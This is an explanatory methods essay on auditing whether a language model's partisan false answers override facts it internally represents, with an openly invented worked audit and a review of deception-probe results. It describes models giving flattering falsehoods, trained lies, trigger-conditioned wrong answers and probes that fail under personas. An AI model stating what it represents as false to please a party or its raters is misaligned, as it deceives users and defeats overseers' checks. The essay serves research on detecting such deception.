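Judging whether an answer overrides a model's knowledge is difficult, even with sound questions, prompts and probes. A false answer that flatters a party can have several causes, and some of them would produce nearly the same results.

### Five explanations for one false answer

Suppose a model incorrectly answers that unemployment rose between 1980 and 1988. Training may have taught it to give a party's answer even when it represents the correct one internally. It may lack the figures and guess in the party's favour, or it may have learned the falsehood from its training text. It may be playing a role that calls for this answer. Or the prompt may have changed what the model represents as true during the conversation.

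A false answer given while playing a role still counts as an override if the model internally represents the correct answer. The table lists such answers separately because playing a partisan on request is not evidence that the model favours that party.

| Explanation | Neutral baseline | Accuracy prompt, compared with placebo | Change of identity | Truth probe | Tests may not separate it from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
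| Override from training | Correct, unless the override is the default answer | More correct answers, if the prompt is strong enough | Errors appear even when the model has no role | Rates the correct statement true | Obedience; learned false belief |
| Ignorance and a congenial guess | Inconsistent, or wrong on exact figures | More "I don't know", few extra correct answers | Guesses follow the party in the prompt | Shows no clear difference between true and false | Learned false belief |
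| False belief learned in training | The same false answer in every wording | Little change | The same false answer for both parties | Rates the false statement true | Override from training; congenial guess |
| Obedience to a role | Correct | More correct answers, if the prompt seems to permit leaving the role | Errors follow the persona, and disappear if only the asker has a party | Rates the correct statement true | Override from training; context-dependent truth |
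| Context-dependent truth | Correct | Hard to predict | Errors follow the persona, and perhaps the asker | Rates the false statement true under the persona only | Obedience |

When a prompt gives the model a partisan persona, an override learned in training and obedience to the prompt would produce the same baseline, the same response to an accuracy prompt and the same probe reading. To tell them apart, the researcher has to assign the party affiliation to the person asking instead of to the model.

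Obedience and context-dependent truth can produce identical answers. The probe should separate them, but its scores can also shift when the model adopts a persona, for reasons unrelated to truth. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) looked at behaviour instead. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have this effect. In more theatrical scenarios, such as one about a secret service agent, Gemini almost always gave its real identity once they said it could stop role-playing. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed what it believed about itself.

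A researcher could likewise tell the model to stop playing a Democrat and ask about unemployment again. But a correct answer wouldn't show whether the model represented that answer as true while playing the Democrat, since what it represents as true might change with the persona and change back when the persona ends. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about models trained to answer wrongly when a trigger appears. Such a model may represent its answer as false, or may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

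A congenial guess looks like a learned false belief if the model guesses the same way every time, but asking for exact figures usually exposes the guess. An override from training is harder to tell from a learned false belief, because the accuracy prompt may be too weak to restore the correct answer and the probe may not detect that the model knows it. The experiments on censored Chinese models showed that an honesty prompt can fail to restore the correct answer.

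### An invented audit of a Republican persona

The figures in this audit are invented. A researcher has 200 questions, each with two possible answers. The false answer favours Republicans on 100 of them and Democrats on the other 100. The model passes the baseline checks on 80 questions in each group, and the researcher sets the other 40 aside. She then asks the 160 known questions under a Republican persona, with and without added text. The model always picks one of the two answers, so each error that disappears becomes a correct answer.

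| | Errors favouring Republicans, of 80 | Errors favouring Democrats, of 80 | Congenial error difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona only | 40 (50%) | 8 (10%) | 40 points |
| Persona and placebo | 36 (45%) | 8 (10%) | 35 points |
| Persona and accuracy prompt | 16 (20%) | 8 (10%) | 10 points |

The eight errors that favour Democrats suggest that the persona also causes ordinary mistakes. If these mistakes favour each party equally often, about 8 of the 40 errors favouring Republicans are ordinary too, leaving about 32 that partisanship might explain. The researcher should also repeat the neutral questions with fresh samples, because she chose the 160 questions for having been answered correctly, and a few of those correct answers will have been luck.

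The accuracy prompt seems to remove 30 points of the difference, but the placebo removes 5 by itself. The request for accuracy therefore adds

35 − 10 = 25 points,

which is 20 of the 80 questions. Across all 160, the share of correct answers is 72.5% with the placebo and 85% with the accuracy prompt. If the accuracy prompt corrects 22 of the placebo's errors and introduces 2 new ones, the standard error of the 25 points is only about 5, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

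Ignorance and learned false beliefs can't easily explain the wrong answers to those 20 questions, because the model produced the correct answers with the persona still in its prompt. Running the same test with a Democratic persona would check whether the accuracy prompt was just pushing answers to the left. Even if the accuracy prompt passes that check, the most likely explanation for the wrong answers is still that the model was obeying its prompt, which told it to be a Republican.

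The researcher therefore removes the persona and has the asker say "I'm a Republican" instead. Suppose the model now makes 10 errors favouring Republicans and 8 favouring Democrats, a difference of 2.5 points. The earlier errors were then probably role-play, and the audit has found little sign that the model favours Republicans. If it instead makes 26 errors favouring Republicans and 8 favouring Democrats, the difference is 22.5 points, and an assigned role can't explain it. The researcher would still have to check that the model wasn't answering as if it were the asker.

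### Correcting the probe's count

Under the persona, the probe rates the correct statement true in 28 of the 40 errors favouring Republicans (70%). To estimate from this how often the model represented the truth, the researcher has to measure how often the probe is right under the same persona.

She first needs the detection rate, meaning how often the probe rates the correct statement true when the model knows the fact but contradicts it while playing a role. von Klinski and colleagues built a suitable set of controls from 15 personas that deny plain facts, such as a flat-earther and a Ptolemaic astronomer. They define a model's default belief as what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie, and check it with five samples per question. They place both the true answer and the persona's false one after the same persona prompt, so that a probe can't succeed by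 detecting the prompt alone.

With this change, several probes that had seemed to work on Llama 3.3 70B failed. One trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest had an AUROC of 0.86 when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant, but 0.44 when both the true and false answers followed the persona prompt. Another, which reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33. The probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed stayed at 0.98. Other checks cannot replace this one. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of their tests for misleading cues but scored 0.17 under the shared persona prompt.

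The researcher also needs the false alarm rate, which is how often the probe rates the correct statement true when the model doesn't hold the fact. She can estimate it from questions that the model consistently gets wrong without a persona. She can start with the 40 questions she set aside, but that is a small sample, and the model may hold some of those facts without ever stating them.

Let *s* be the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *x* the number of errors in which the model still represents the correct answer. The expected count is *sx* + *f*(40 − *x*). Setting it equal to 28 gives

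*x* = (28 − 40*f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The table assumes a detection rate of 90%. The ranges allow for sampling error in the count of 28 but not in the two rates, so they are too narrow.

| False alarm rate | Estimated errors with the truth still represented, of 40 | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 23 to 37 |
| 50% | 20 | 6 to 34 |
| 60% | 13 | 0 to 32 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 to 28 |

If the probe's false alarm rate is 10%, its readings support the conclusion that most of the errors are overrides. If the rate is 70%, we would expect the same 28 readings even if none of the errors were overrides, so the researcher has to judge from the accuracy prompt alone. High rates can easily arise. For example, if the researcher counts the higher-scoring of the two possible answers as the one the probe rates true, the probe will be right about half the time on facts the model doesn't know.

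Comparing the two tests question by question gives a further check. Suppose the accuracy prompt corrects 24 of the 40 errors and leaves 16 uncorrected. If the probe rated the correct statement true in 22 of the 24 and 6 of the 16, the tests are probably detecting the same knowledge. If the counts are instead 17 and 11, about 70% in both groups, the probe's rating is unrelated to whether the model can recover the fact.

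We shouldn't expect probe scores and behaviour to agree perfectly. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, models under challenge defended a persona's false claim about 7% of the time when the claim's probe score was one standard deviation below average, and 27% of the time when it was one standard deviation above. The correlation was only 0.21. The paper argues that probes and behaviour each mislead when used alone, which is a good reason to collect both.

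### When the false answer is the default

The claim that preference training made a model favour the people who rated its answers is about the answers it gives without a persona. Obedience to an assigned role therefore can't explain them. But the researcher can no longer use the neutral baseline, her best evidence of what the model knows, because it is now the answer in question.

Suppose a different model, asked the same 200 questions with no persona, gives 30 false answers that favour Democrats and 12 that favour Republicans. The difference is 18 points. To find out which facts it holds, the researcher asks for them in other ways. She has a self-described Republican ask for the figures, sets calculations that depend on them, and shows the model its own answer as if another model had written it. The model consistently supplies the correct answer for 14 of the 30 errors and 5 of the 12. Suppose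 it also passes these checks on every question it got right by default. The error rates on known facts are then

14 / (70 + 14) = 16.7% and 5 / (88 + 5) = 5.4%,

and the congenial error difference is about 11 points instead of 18.

The 14 errors favouring Democrats are probably overrides. The other 16 could be learned false beliefs, consistent guesses or overrides that the checks failed to reveal. The researcher should report these 16 as undetermined, because failing to find knowledge of the correct answer doesn't show that the model lacks it.

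A probe would help less here than in the persona audit, because probes do much worse on trained lies than on prompted ones. In Cooney's tests, one probe's balanced accuracy fell from 85% to 52%, and another's from 81% to 65% (chance is 50%). A language-model judge that read the models' written reasoning reached 82%, partly because the experiment kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

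Cooney also points out that this kind of testing is circular. To confirm that a model believes the opposite of what it says, a researcher has to detect the lie by some other means, so researchers can test detectors only on lies they can already detect another way. If a default override leaves no trace in any prompt, task or probe, nobody can distinguish it from a learned false belief.

Attributing the 11-point difference to the raters requires two more tests. The first is to measure the difference in the checkpoint from just before preference training. Suppose it was already 9 points. Preference training then added about 2, which is well within the sampling error, since the error on the 11-point figure alone is nearly 5 points. The second test is to train copies of the model on Republicans' ratings. Even a larger rise could be attributed to the raters' politics only if those copies leaned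 the other way.

### What "knows" can mean here

Each of these verdicts depends on the claim that the model knows a fact. Bullock and Lenz define knowledge in survey respondents as confident belief in a true statement, and a belief as a set of probabilities over the possible answers. This definition works for people, who clearly have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes a model's knowing something from our coming to know it by using the model, which requires only that the information is stored somewhere in the model. An almanac, for example, contains the unemployment rate for 1988 without believing it. Passing the baseline checks therefore shows at least that people can learn the figure from the model, but it doesn't establish that the model believes it.

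Interpretationism, as Smolin and Wilder summarise it, is the philosophical view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs and desires predicts its actions well enough. Smith and colleagues adopt a version of this view and explain why it is hard to apply to models. If we know what an animal wants, we can infer what it believes from what it does. With a model we are unsure of both, so many combinations of beliefs and desires fit the same behaviour. For example, a model might falsely say that unemployment rose because it believes unemployment fell but wants to please Democrats, or because it believes unemployment rose and wants to be accurate.

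Moreover, a model in a chat does little except make statements. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act, since actions can contradict assertions. For example, a researcher could ask a model to write a report on the 1980s economy and a program that estimates how many people were out of work each year. If the program uses an unemployment rate that falls from 7.1% to 5.5%, but the model writes in the report that unemployment rose, the contradiction is better evidence of an override than two conflicting chat replies.

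Representationalism, the other main view, requires an internal state that stands for the fact and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: what a probe reads from the representation should be mostly correct on facts the model ought to have learned.
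- Coherence: the readings should fit together. If the model represents "unemployment was higher in 1980 than in 1988" as true, it should do the same for "unemployment was lower in 1988 than in 1980" and represent the negation as false.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading truth should work across subjects, such as cities and unemployment. Herrmann and Levinstein include this partly for practical reasons, since people couldn't make use of a representation that had to be decoded afresh for each topic.
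- Use: the model should rely on the representation in deciding what to output.

A representation can influence behaviour without being stated, so an override may meet the last criterion even though the correct figure doesn't determine the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model trying to deceive would also do better with true beliefs. They illustrate the criterion with a model that recommends an umbrella for the rain, but recommends a newspaper once a researcher pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. The equivalent test for unemployment is to push the representation of the 5.5% figure towards false and check whether the model's estimate of the number out of work changes.

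*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises a harder objection by questioning whether representations count as beliefs if they don't stably guide behaviour across prompts. An override is a case of that instability. von Klinski and colleagues avoid the problem by stipulating that only the ordinary assistant's belief counts, even while the model plays someone else. This is a sensible rule for detecting falsehoods, but a researcher who used the persona's belief as the standard would call the same answer honest. Cooney is stricter and counts a false statement as a lie only if the model holds the contrary belief in the context where it makes the statement.

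Latent knowledge, as defined here, is weaker than that, because the model only has to show the correct answer in some setting. Based on the baseline checks, a researcher can write that the model "can state" the unemployment figures. If an accuracy prompt recovers the figures, the researcher can write that the model "could retrieve them under the persona". To write that the model "knew its answer was false when it gave it", the researcher would need a probe that passes its controls under the persona, and evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads.

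### What a report should disclose

Readers can't judge a claim of override unless they can check how the researcher decided what the model knows. A report should at least publish every question with its correct answer, source and date, the evidence for which party each false answer favours, the rule for counting a fact as known, and the number of questions on each side that met that rule. It should also give the exact wording of the personas, asker cues, accuracy prompts and placebos, the model version and sampling settings, and whether the model could reason at length or search the web. For each condition, it should separately count correct answers, errors favouring each party, refusals and "I don't know" answers.

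For the probe, the report should describe the training statements, the layer and position it reads, and the threshold and how it was set, since an error in the threshold can change the results. In an experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, a probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. When Cooney repeated the experiment, correcting a fault in the threshold code lowered the figure to 73%. AUROCs alone are not enough. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. The report should therefore give detection and false alarm rates at the threshold it used, under the same persona and separately for each party's statements. It should also give the scores of random directions and of a classifier given only the text.

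When researchers try many prompts, layers and probes, some combinations will seem to show overrides by chance, so the report should list everything they tried and state which analyses they fixed in advance. Al Zami and colleagues fixed six tests before comparing their main persona direction with directions built from random roles, and reported that two failed. If the tests find no override, the report should also give their results on a model with known overrides, including the weakest bias they could detect. It should name the explanations the tests did not rule out and publish the model's answers in full, so that others can rescore them under a different definition of what the model knew.
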